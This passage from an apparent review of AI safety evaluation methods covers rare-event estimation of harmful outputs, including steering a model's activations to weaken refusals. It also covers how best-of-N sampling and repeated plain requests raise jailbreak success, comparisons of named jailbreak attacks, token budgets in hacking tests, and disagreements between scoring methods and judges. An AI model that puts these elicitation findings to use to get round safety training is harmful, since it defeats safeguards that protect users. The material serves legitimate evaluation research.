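Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the general problem of estimating probabilities too small to measure by random sampling. Using small models that always choose the most probable token, they estimated how often a random input would produce a particular output. Searching for inputs that produce the output, then correcting for the bias this introduces, worked better than extrapolating from the model's logits, and both methods worked better than plain sampling.

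Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, the search for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero, which an auditor could mistake for safety. The strongest earlier method based on internal activations tended to overestimate. Their method was often more accurate when errors in both directions counted equally, but the overestimating method could do better when underestimates were penalized heavily. All this work concerns single tokens in small models, which is far from measuring harmful advice from a deployed model.

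Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful answers directly. They used *importance sampling*, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration. They made the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. The estimate from k answers is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

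where h(x) is 1 if a judge calls answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to that answer. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully half the time, and its harmful answers are 5,000 times less probable in the original. Each then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate comes out at one in 10,000.

The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would include an answer that rare only 5 per cent of the time. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which are unreliable for the lowest rates. The method requires the model's weights. Angell and colleagues propose an extension to reasoning models, but it needs the probabilities of both the reasoning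 and the answer, and developers of the leading closed models provide neither.

An accurate estimate for one request may not hold for a paraphrase. Angell and colleagues used another model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19 per cent under the worst rewording.

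Text-only evaluators can sometimes get past the 3/n limit too. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a reply above some length, one in ten of those produces a much longer reply, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, then the extreme reply has a probability of one in a thousand. At each step, the method generates new prompts close to the ones whose replies came nearest to the rare event. It needed as few as 200 evaluations and worked on two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

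Eshra and colleagues tested for overlong and repetitive replies, which come in degrees. A flat refusal doesn't show how close the model came to complying, so the ladder would be harder to build for harmful answers. The study's probabilities also apply to artificial prompts assembled from another model's vocabulary, and the researchers warn against reading these probabilities as rates in real use.

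Jones and colleagues took a different approach, which was to forecast. They measured each request's probability of producing a target behaviour and looked at how the highest of these grew with the number of requests. If p is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, then −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with log n. This means the exponent of p shrinks by a roughly constant factor for each tenfold increase in requests. If p is 10^−6 for one request in a hundred and 10^−4 for one in a thousand, the exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or about 0.2 per cent, for one in 10,000 and 1.7 per cent for one in 100,000.

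They tested such forecasts on Claude models, using up to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of a fixed sentence, but a smaller experiment with sampled answers also gave accurate results. The method assumes that future requests resemble those in the test, but attackers who adapt to the model will send different ones.

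### How the number of attempts changes a ranking

The *sampling budget* is the number of answers an evaluator may draw for each request. Many attack success rates count a request as a success for the attacker if any of K answers is harmful. When the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving an unsafe answer on each independent attempt, the chance of getting at least one unsafe answer is about 60 per cent after 90 attempts and about 98 per cent after 400.

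Changing the number of attempts can reverse the order of two models. Suppose model A has an 8 per cent chance of answering any given request harmfully on each attempt, while model B always answers harmfully on 10 per cent of requests and never on the rest. Both face the same requests, the same judge and the same level of access.

| Attempts per request | Success rate against A | Success rate against B | Model that looks safer |
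|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 10% | A |
| 2 | 15% | 10% | B |
| 5 | 34% | 10% | B |
| 20 | 81% | 10% | B |

The ranking reverses at the second attempt, although every figure in the table is correct. The figures for one and 20 attempts estimate different quantities. The one-attempt figures are relevant to people who ask once and give up, and the 20-attempt figures to an attacker who keeps trying.

Nobody can convert one column's figures into another's from the average alone. Putting B's average of 10 per cent into the formula would give 88 per cent after 20 attempts, when the true figure is 10. The evaluator has to know how the risk varies between requests, which means sampling each request several times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small number of attempts per request to predict the success rate at a larger budget.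 It assumes that the requests' probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The expected success rate after N attempts is then

1 − Beta(α, β + N) / Beta(α, β)

where Beta is a standard mathematical function. If α is 10 and β is 90, most requests have a probability near 10 per cent, and the success rate after 20 attempts is 85 per cent. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the average is still 10 per cent, but most requests are almost perfectly safe and a few nearly always fail. The rate after 20 attempts is then 31 per cent.

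Angell and colleagues observed such a flip in real models. They gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request at a temperature of 0, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of requests. In the repeated samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, Llama failed on fewer requests than Qwen at first but overtook Qwen after 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000, Llama had failed on 74.0 per cent of requests and Qwen on 63.9 per cent.

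The judge's errors may account for some of this. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would report at least one harmful answer for 63 per cent of requests after 10,000 samples, even if every answer were harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge makes mistakes, and a small difference in its error rate between the two models could affect their order. The flip is therefore good evidence that the budget alone can change a published ranking, but weaker evidence about which model is more dangerous.

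### One chance against 392

Unequal numbers of attempts have also distorted published comparisons of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized a study for comparing one response per request from GCG, an older attack, with the best of 392 from an attack called Generation Exploitation. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, GCG succeeded on 31 per cent of requests and Generation Exploitation on 89 per cent. Generation Exploitation drew eight answers under each of 49 sampling settings and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful. With 392 attempts per request, an attack with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have a success rate of 98 per cent.

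They then tested whether the sampling settings themselves made the model less safe, as the original study had concluded. They drew 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each setting from the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the risk for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for many others, so the average changed little, but repeated sampling magnified the small new risks.

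Even plain requests can often succeed with enough attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests whose harmfulness they had questioned, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one attempt succeeded for 83 per cent of the requests. In the study that supplied them, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88 per cent on the same model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60 per cent. The plain requests had scored 31 per cent in that study, with one attempt each. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap between 83 and 88 per cent means little. A jailbreak's advantage over a plain request sent once may still come largely from its extra attempts.

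### Eight attacks, three models and three scorers

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (October 2026) varied both the scorer and the number of attempts in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. The first scorer, keyword matching, counted a reply as a successful attack if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which judged whether the reply was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was.

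The table gives each attack's average success rate over the three models, calculated from the published results.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
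| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attack that uses low-resource languages came first under two scorers and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such replies contain no refusal phrases, but they don't help an attacker. Compared with Qwen3-30B, the classifier counted fewer successes for DeepInception (none) and far more for the low-resource languages.

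Changing the number of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks, this time with Qwen3-30B as the only scorer and Vicuna as the only target. Rewriting first had up to 25 attempts, across five separate searches, and succeeded on 64 per cent of requests. DeepInception had one attempt and succeeded on 32 per cent. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five attempts, rewriting fell to 16 per cent and DeepInception rose to 66 per cent. The number of attempts may not explain the whole change, because rewriting also went from five starting points to one.

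In a third experiment, they sent the 50 requests to Llama 2-7B without any attack, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. With one answer per request, all three scorers had given a success rate of zero. With 100 answers per request, the rate was 100 per cent by keyword matching, 80 per cent by the classifier and 50 per cent by Qwen3-30B. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. One of the researchers, reading informally and without written criteria, estimated the rate at about 42 per cent. This suggests that repeating the requests was enough to get real harmful answers from a model that had seemed to refuse everything.

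Nguyen and colleagues limit their claims to reversals between attacks. The overall order of the models was the same under every scorer. Vicuna was the most vulnerable, and adding up the published results puts Qwen3 second and Llama 2 third. Within single attacks, the order of the models sometimes changed. Under PAIR, the classifier counted 30 successes out of 50 against Llama 2 and 22 against Vicuna, while the scorer Qwen3-30B counted 4 and 17. The classifier's gap of eight requests could easily be chance, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of scorer can reverse the order of two models.

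All the models were small, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment or validate Qwen3-30B as a scorer. That model also helped construct two of the attacks, including PAIR. The gap between 96.0 and 2.7 per cent is too large for sampling error to explain, but smaller differences in the table deserve little weight.

### Token budgets in tests of dangerous abilities

Evaluators who test what a model can do for an attacker also limit the number of tokens it can use, to control costs. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task, needs tokens for every step. If the limit stops an agent that would have succeeded, the model looks less dangerous than it is.

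The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied this with the security firm Irregular. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes hacking exercises with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8 per cent of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and newer models gained more than older ones. An attempt at the highest limit cost about $10 on average, but a full evaluation needs many attempts.

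The token limit also affects estimates of how fast the danger is growing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, defined here as how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the larger budget. Comparing an older model's score at one budget with a newer model's at the other would therefore misrepresent the rate of progress.

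Using more tokens raises scores more on some tests than on others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On HealthBench, a medical test, a much larger increase in the limit added 0.3 points.

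The models in these experiments could also submit several answers and earn credit for the best. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, resubmission added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it did not. Two evaluators with the same token limit can therefore get different scores if they treat resubmission differently. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) adds that a score still rising at the largest budget should count only as a lower bound on the model's ability.

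A larger token budget does not always change a comparison. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open models with the closed models that performed most like them on short hacking tasks, and the matches were the same at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. On a simulated 32-step attack, however, a small budget would have made the open model GLM-5.2 look equal to Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model tested and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh, but then it stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

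## Experiments that score the same model by likelihood, multiple choice and free text

Some experiments keep the model fixed and change only how they score it. Most use open-weight models, which allow both likelihood and free-text scoring. Experiments on closed models can usually compare only methods that work on text.

### How likelihood scoring works

In likelihood scoring, a program appends each listed answer to the question in turn, runs the model on the text and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice.

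Suppose the diary question has two options. "No" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2. "Only in an emergency" is four tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5, −0.4, −0.2 and −0.3, which add up to −2.4. "No" is more likely, with a probability of 30 per cent against 9 per cent.

Totals favour short answers because every extra token lowers the sum. Some programs therefore divide the total by the number of tokens, which is called *length normalisation*. "No" stays at −1.2, but "Only in an emergency" rises to −0.6, so the program records it as the model's answer instead, even though the model's probabilities have not changed.

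A common shortcut is to label the options A, B and C and compare only the probabilities of the letters. Each letter is normally one token, so this removes the effect of answer length, but it makes the comparison sensitive to any bias the model has toward a particular letter. The shortcut also requires less access, because an API's short list of the most probable tokens will often include the letters.

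Free-text scoring comes in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the prompt lists the options and a program searches the model's reply for the selected option. In the open-ended form, the prompt omits the options, and an automated judge or a person classifies the reply.

A model's score can depend on how a program finds the chosen option in its replies. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) describes a program that accepted any capital letter standing alone, so it counted the "I" in "I can determine that" as the model's answer. With this bug, two agent frameworks differed by 48 percentage points on a test of factual recall. Fixing it reduced the gap to 15 points. Llama 4 tended to reason at length before answering, so taking the last answer in each reply instead of the first raised its score on a bias test from 76.7 to 93.0 per cent.

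### When the first token and the written answer differ

Early evaluations of chat models often compared the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether the most probable letter matched the answer the model then wrote. They gave six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. A classifier that was 99 per cent accurate in testing identified the answer in each written reply.

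The first-token method and the model's written reply disagreed on up to 66.2 per cent of answers for the smallest Llama 2 model, but only 13.3 per cent for the largest. Many mismatches occurred when the model refused to answer. A model that begins its reply with "I cannot" still gives some probability to each answer letter, so the first-token method can record a choice the model never made. Other replies opened with a phrase such as "Sure" before giving an answer.

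The effect of refusals was clearest on MMLU, where the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in the subject "moral scenarios". It failed the subject completely when Wang and colleagues scored its text, but did much better when they scored its first-token probabilities. In a safety test, the first-token method could therefore hide refusals, whether they are the right response or the excessive refusal the test is meant to measure.

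Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, reduced the mismatch for most models but did not eliminate it. Including an example in the prompt often increased the mismatch. When the prompt contained a sample question with "C" as its answer, the first-token method gave C about 85 per cent of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the written answers were spread more evenly.

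The models date from 2023. The study tested only first-token scoring, so its results do not show how well the probabilities of whole answers match what a model writes.

### When probabilities and samples must disagree

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compared whole-sentence probabilities with generated text as ways to measure misgendering, which here means using the wrong pronoun for a person whose pronouns have already appeared in the text. The study tested six open models on three datasets with the pronouns "he", "she", "they" and "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun.

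In the probability version, a program filled a gap in a sentence with each pronoun in turn and chose the sentence with the lowest *perplexity*, a measure based on the average log-probability per token. Averaging per token matters because models tend to split forms of "xe" into more tokens than common pronouns. In the generation version, the model continued the text from just before the gap, and a program checked the first pronoun the model wrote.

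The two methods gave conflicting verdicts in 20.2 per cent of cases, and in 24.2 per cent of those involving "xe". Subramonian and colleagues also derived the lowest possible rate of disagreement when the next word is a pronoun and the program samples it at random:

minimum disagreement = 1 − (probability of the top pronoun / total probability of all the pronouns)

Suppose the next word is "she" with a probability of 0.30, "he" with 0.15, "they" with 0.04 and "xe" with 0.01. These add up to 0.50, so a sampled pronoun is "she" 60 per cent of the time. Likelihood scoring always chooses the most probable pronoun, so the two methods differ at least 40 per cent of the time. They can agree perfectly only if one pronoun has all the probability. The verdicts may differ less often than the pronouns, because two different wrong pronouns get the same verdict.

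The words after the gap can increase the disagreement. Likelihood scoring takes the whole sentence into account, but a model writing from left to right fills the gap before it has produced the rest. If the rest of the sentence is three times as probable after "he" as after "she", "he" now scores 0.45 against 0.30 for "she", so likelihood scoring selects "he". The model still writes "he" only 30 per cent of the time, so the disagreement rises to 70 per cent. Setting the temperature to 0 would not remove the disagreement, because the model would then always write "she".

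Agreement was better when the sentences resembled the model's own writing. On MISGENDERED, which uses template sentences written by researchers, the correlation between the two sets of verdicts was close to zero. On TANGO, where the researchers built the probability test from text the models had generated, the correlations ranged from about 0.40 to 0.76. Low correlations are partly due to lopsided data, since two tests that nearly always return "correct" can agree often and still be almost uncorrelated.

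The generation method also had faults. The researchers read 2,400 generated passages and found that the program checking them missed wrong pronouns later in the text and sometimes counted pronouns that referred to someone else. Models also avoided pronouns by repeating the person's name, which the program counted as correct. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the program.

### How often a ranking reverses

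A disagreement on single answers may cancel out in an average, so it need not change which model looks safer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested rankings directly. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) and five benchmarks:

- **TruthfulQA** tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- **BBQ** tests for social bias in answers to questions.
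- **CrowS-Pairs** tests whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences.
- **ToxiGen** tests whether it recognises implicit hate speech.
- **XSTest** tests whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

For each benchmark, the experiments varied the prompt (four versions), the number of solved examples in it (none, three or five), the sampling settings (three) and the scoring method (likelihood or free text). Likelihood scoring involves no sampling, so it has 12 combinations of settings, while free text has 36. CrowS-Pairs can be scored only by likelihood. In total, there are 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings.

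Li and colleagues then counted how often each of two models came out ahead. If the first model wins under N+ settings and the second under N−, out of |C| settings in all, the *flip rate* is

flip rate = min(N+, N−) / |C|

This is the share of settings that go against the more common verdict. It is 0 if one model never loses and cannot exceed 0.5.

Suppose the free-text settings favour Model 1 by 23 to 13. The flip rate is then 13/36, or 0.361. If all 12 likelihood settings favour Model 2, adding them changes the majority verdict to Model 2, by 25 to 23, and raises the flip rate to 23/48, or 0.479. These counts are one possible split consistent with the published TruthfulQA figures in the table below, which shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models for each benchmark.

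| Benchmark | Likelihood only | Free text only | Both allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 0.361 | 0.479 |
| BBQ | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.438 |
| ToxiGen | 0.417 | 0.361 | 0.354 |
| XSTest | 0.167 | 0.361 | 0.292 |

On TruthfulQA, likelihood scoring ranked the three models in the same order under all 12 settings, but free-text scoring often ranked them differently. An evaluator who used only likelihood scoring would not have seen this disagreement.

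The columns differ in sampling as well as scoring method, because the free-text settings include random sampling and the likelihood settings do not. A smaller check on TruthfulQA keeps the prompt the same across scoring methods, gives no solved examples and always takes the most probable token. With the simplest prompt, changing only the scoring method moved Yi from first place to last. Free-text scoring ranked Yi first, Mistral second and Qwen third, while likelihood scoring ranked Mistral first, Qwen second and Yi last. Both orders held in three random subsets of the questions.

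Results on ToxiGen and XSTest suggest that the scoring method does not explain every reversal. On both benchmarks, the flip rate was no higher when both scoring methods were allowed than with free text alone. On XSTest, free text alone produced all six possible rankings of the three models, although the sixth appeared only at the highest temperature, 0.7. An evaluator who fixed the scoring method could still have obtained almost any ranking by changing the prompt or the sampling settings.

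The flip rate ignores the size of each lead, so a model that wins by one question counts the same as one that wins by fifty. Each benchmark had about 295 questions, so a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Some reversals between closely matched models could therefore be due to chance. Li and colleagues also chose the settings by hand, so a flip rate of 0.479 does not mean that nearly half of published comparisons are wrong. All three models were small and ran with compressed weights.

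A pass-or-fail result would be just as sensitive to the settings. With a pass mark of 50 per cent on TruthfulQA, Mistral passed under 24 of the 48 settings.

### Three programs that all read probabilities

Evaluators who all use likelihood scoring can still get different results. Li and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used evaluation packages, lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect AI, with nominally the same settings and 300 questions per test. On TruthfulQA the scores were 46.0, 61.7 and 67.7 per cent, a spread of 21.7 points. On BBQ the model scored 91.0 per cent with HELM and 68.3 per cent with Inspect AI, a difference of 22.7 points.

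All three packages used probabilities on TruthfulQA, but lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, HELM used its own format for joining each answer to the question, and Inspect AI compared the probabilities of the option letters. The packages also wrapped the questions in different text and may have drawn different questions from the benchmark. The spread on TruthfulQA is more than five standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed. A report that gives only "TruthfulQA, likelihood scoring, no examples" does not contain enough information to reproduce the score.

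### What happens when the options disappear

Even with closed models, evaluators can remove the answer options and let the model answer in its own words. Gringras did this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. It answered each version once directly and once through a set-up that asked the full question three times and combined the answers, for a total of 4,400 evaluations.

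| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded figures. Models looked safer on all three safety tests when they weren't given answer options, but they did worse on general knowledge, where a list of answers helps a model recognise the right one. Applying the same correction to all open-ended scores would therefore move some of them in the wrong direction.

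The sycophancy questions ask for an opinion after describing a person who holds a particular view, and the score is the share of answers that do not simply agree with that person. The effect of removing the options varied widely between models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
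| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

In a test of 70 questions, GPT-5.2 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the multiple-choice form, but Opus 4.6 led by 15 points in the open-ended form. In the study's main experiment, which used about 500 multiple-choice questions of the same kind, Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.2 by 49.0 to 42.5 per cent. GPT-5.2's lead in the smaller multiple-choice test may therefore be an accident of which 70 questions Gringras used.

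The evidence is stronger for a difference in how much the two models changed. Opus 4.6 gained 30 points more than GPT-5.2, which is about 2.6 standard errors on a rough calculation that treats each model's two answers to a question as one. This is an interaction between model and protocol, so applying the same correction to both models would not remove it.

On BBQ, the models' scores ranged from 90.0 to 96.7 per cent in multiple choice but only from 97.5 to 100 per cent in the open-ended form, so the open-ended scores would give an evaluator little basis for ranking these models.

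The scoring method changed along with the format. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended ones, so a lenient judge could produce the same gains as a real change in the models' answers. The lower MMLU scores suggest that the judge was not lenient on every test, but it had separate instructions for each one and may still have been lenient on others. An AI audit of 30 open-ended BBQ replies found no sign of leniency, though 30 replies from one test are too few to rule it out. The test of facts about AI was meant as a control, but it had only ten questions, and the 95 per cent interval for the change in its score runs from −16 to +15 points.

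An evaluator could separate the two effects by having the same judge score the multiple-choice replies too. Any difference between the judge's and the program's scores on those replies would come from the scorer. If the judge's scores still differed between the two forms, the cause would be the format or the judge treating the two kinds of reply differently. The experiment by Li and colleagues has a similar limitation, because switching from likelihood to free text changes both the evidence and the program that interprets it.

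Gringras built the test software mainly with the help of Opus 4.6, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Either fact could have affected Opus 4.6's results in ways that are hard to detect, so independent researchers need to repeat the comparison with GPT-5.2.

### A harness that changes the question

A *harness* is the software around a model in a test, including its prompts, tools and control logic. It can change the format of a question without the evaluator noticing. In the main experiment, Gringras compared asking questions directly with asking them through three harnesses, using six models, four safety benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. With two of the harnesses, one that let the model use simple tools and one that added a critic, the average score stayed within 2 points of the direct-question score.

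The third harness, *map-reduce*, has the model split a task into parts, answer each part separately and combine the answers. It lowered the average safety score from 75.9 to 68.6 per cent, a fall of 7.3 points (95 per cent interval 6.4 to 8.1). The fall was largest on TruthfulQA, from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent.

Gringras traced the answer options through a sample of 150 runs. The original question included options in 75 of them, but those options almost never reached the steps that answered the separate parts. Only the final step received the full question again. The model was therefore working on something close to an open-ended question before it had to choose from a list.

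To test this explanation, Gringras put the options back into every step for 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This recovered 91 per cent of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66 per cent for DeepSeek, 63 per cent for Mistral and 40 per cent for GPT-5.2, but none of it for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may have helped. Missing options probably explain much, but not all, of the fall on these two benchmarks for some models.

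On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but some models changed much more. Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points, from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, while Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points, from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent.

### What a combined safety score can tell

If scores vary so much, averaging over several tests and harnesses might still reveal which models are safer overall. Gringras assessed this with *generalizability theory*, a branch of psychometrics that separates stable differences between test takers from differences caused by the conditions of the test. Its main result is the coefficient G:

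G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(error)]

V(model) is the variance between models that would remain if we averaged over every benchmark and harness of the same general kind. V(error) is the variance that arises because the study included only four benchmarks and four harnesses, and models do relatively better on some than on others. If G is 1, choosing different benchmarks and harnesses would not change the gaps between models, and if G is 0, the observed gaps come entirely from that choice.

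Gringras estimated G at 0.251. V(model) was about 0.00069, or a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points between models. Together, these imply an error with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. On these figures, a model's position in the combined ranking depends more on the choice of tests and harnesses than on any general level of safety.

However, the 95 per cent interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the combined score could be useless or fairly good. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation included only five models (Gemini 3 Pro had no valid sycophancy results). The estimate also rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and fell to 0 when Gringras included data that the study had excluded. This uncertainty is a good reason not to base release decisions on the combined score, but it does not show that the models have no stable differences.

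A low G does not necessarily mean that the individual tests are poor. Bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal are different traits, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. G also does not measure the effect of removing the answer options, because the calculation did not include the open-ended versions. Gringras estimated that extending the study to 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses would raise G to only 0.51.

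### Where the methods agree

Likelihood and free-text scores tend to agree when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer and states that answer at the start of its reply. They agree even more closely when both methods estimate the same average over the same options, as in Contreras's questionnaire study.

Average scores can also agree when individual answers do not. On MMLU, Wang and colleagues found that first-token and text scoring gave accuracies within 0.8 points of each other for each of the three Mistral-family models, with the smallest difference being 0.4 points. Yet the two methods gave different answers to between 9 and 15 per cent of the questions. The errors largely cancelled out, so either method would do for comparing these models' averages, but not for finding the questions a model gets wrong. The errors did not cancel out for the smallest Llama 2 model, which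 scored 41.0 per cent by text and 34.9 per cent by first token.

On some tests, larger models' scores varied less with the prompt and scoring method. Li and colleagues repeated a small part of their experiment with Qwen-2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B, using two prompts and both scoring methods. On ToxiGen and XSTest, each model's highest and lowest scores were 2 to 7 points apart, compared with 10 to 35 points for the smaller versions. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew with model size, from 49 to 63 points for Qwen and from 22 to 28 for Yi, and on BBQ it stayed above 40 points for both.

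## Experiments that change the automated judge

Studies that change the answer format tend to change the scorer as well. Researchers can isolate the scorer's effect by saving a model's answers and having several judges label the same text.

### What a judge consists of

A judge is an AI model plus everything that tells it how to label an answer. The instructions give it a role and a task, sometimes with solved examples. The rubric defines what counts as harmful. The scale sets the available marks, such as "yes" and "no" or the numbers from 1 to 5. On a longer scale, a threshold determines which marks count as unsafe.

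Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five popular safety benchmarks that all take their harm categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. Their scorers still look for different things:

| Benchmark | Judge model | Scale | What makes an answer unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Yes or no | It raises an ethical concern |
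| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 1 to 5 | It complies with a request that breaks the policy (a mark of 4 or 5) |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Yes or no | It contains specific harmful details |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | 0 to 1 | It does not refuse, and it is specific and convincing |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Yes or no | It provides some level of answer |

Suppose someone asks how criminals use data breaches to obtain private information, and a model explains the general mechanism without giving any steps. If both scorers apply their own rubrics correctly, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer should mark the response as unsafe because the model answered, while the JailbreakBench scorer should pass it because it contains no specific harmful details.

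### Why researchers re-score saved answers

When the judges all score the same saved answers, only the judge differs. If each judge scored newly generated answers instead, the gap between their results would also include chance differences between the answers.

This method needs only text, so it also works on closed models. An evaluator with saved answers from two models can have each of two judges score both sets, which gives the four scores needed to measure the interaction between model and judge.

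Chouldechova and colleagues show how such an interaction arises. Let α be the share of a model's answers that are truly harmful, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected attack success rate is then

expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's answers are harmful and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both models. Yet it is expected to flag 46 per cent of the first model's answers as harmful and 60 per cent of the second's, because it flags 76 per cent of the first model's harmful answers and 16 per cent of its harmless ones, but 90 and 30 per cent of the second model's. A single accuracy figure therefore does not show that a judge treats two models alike. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which two judges,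 one based on rules and the other on GPT-4, often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made such errors with other models.

### Swapping scorers and swapping prompts

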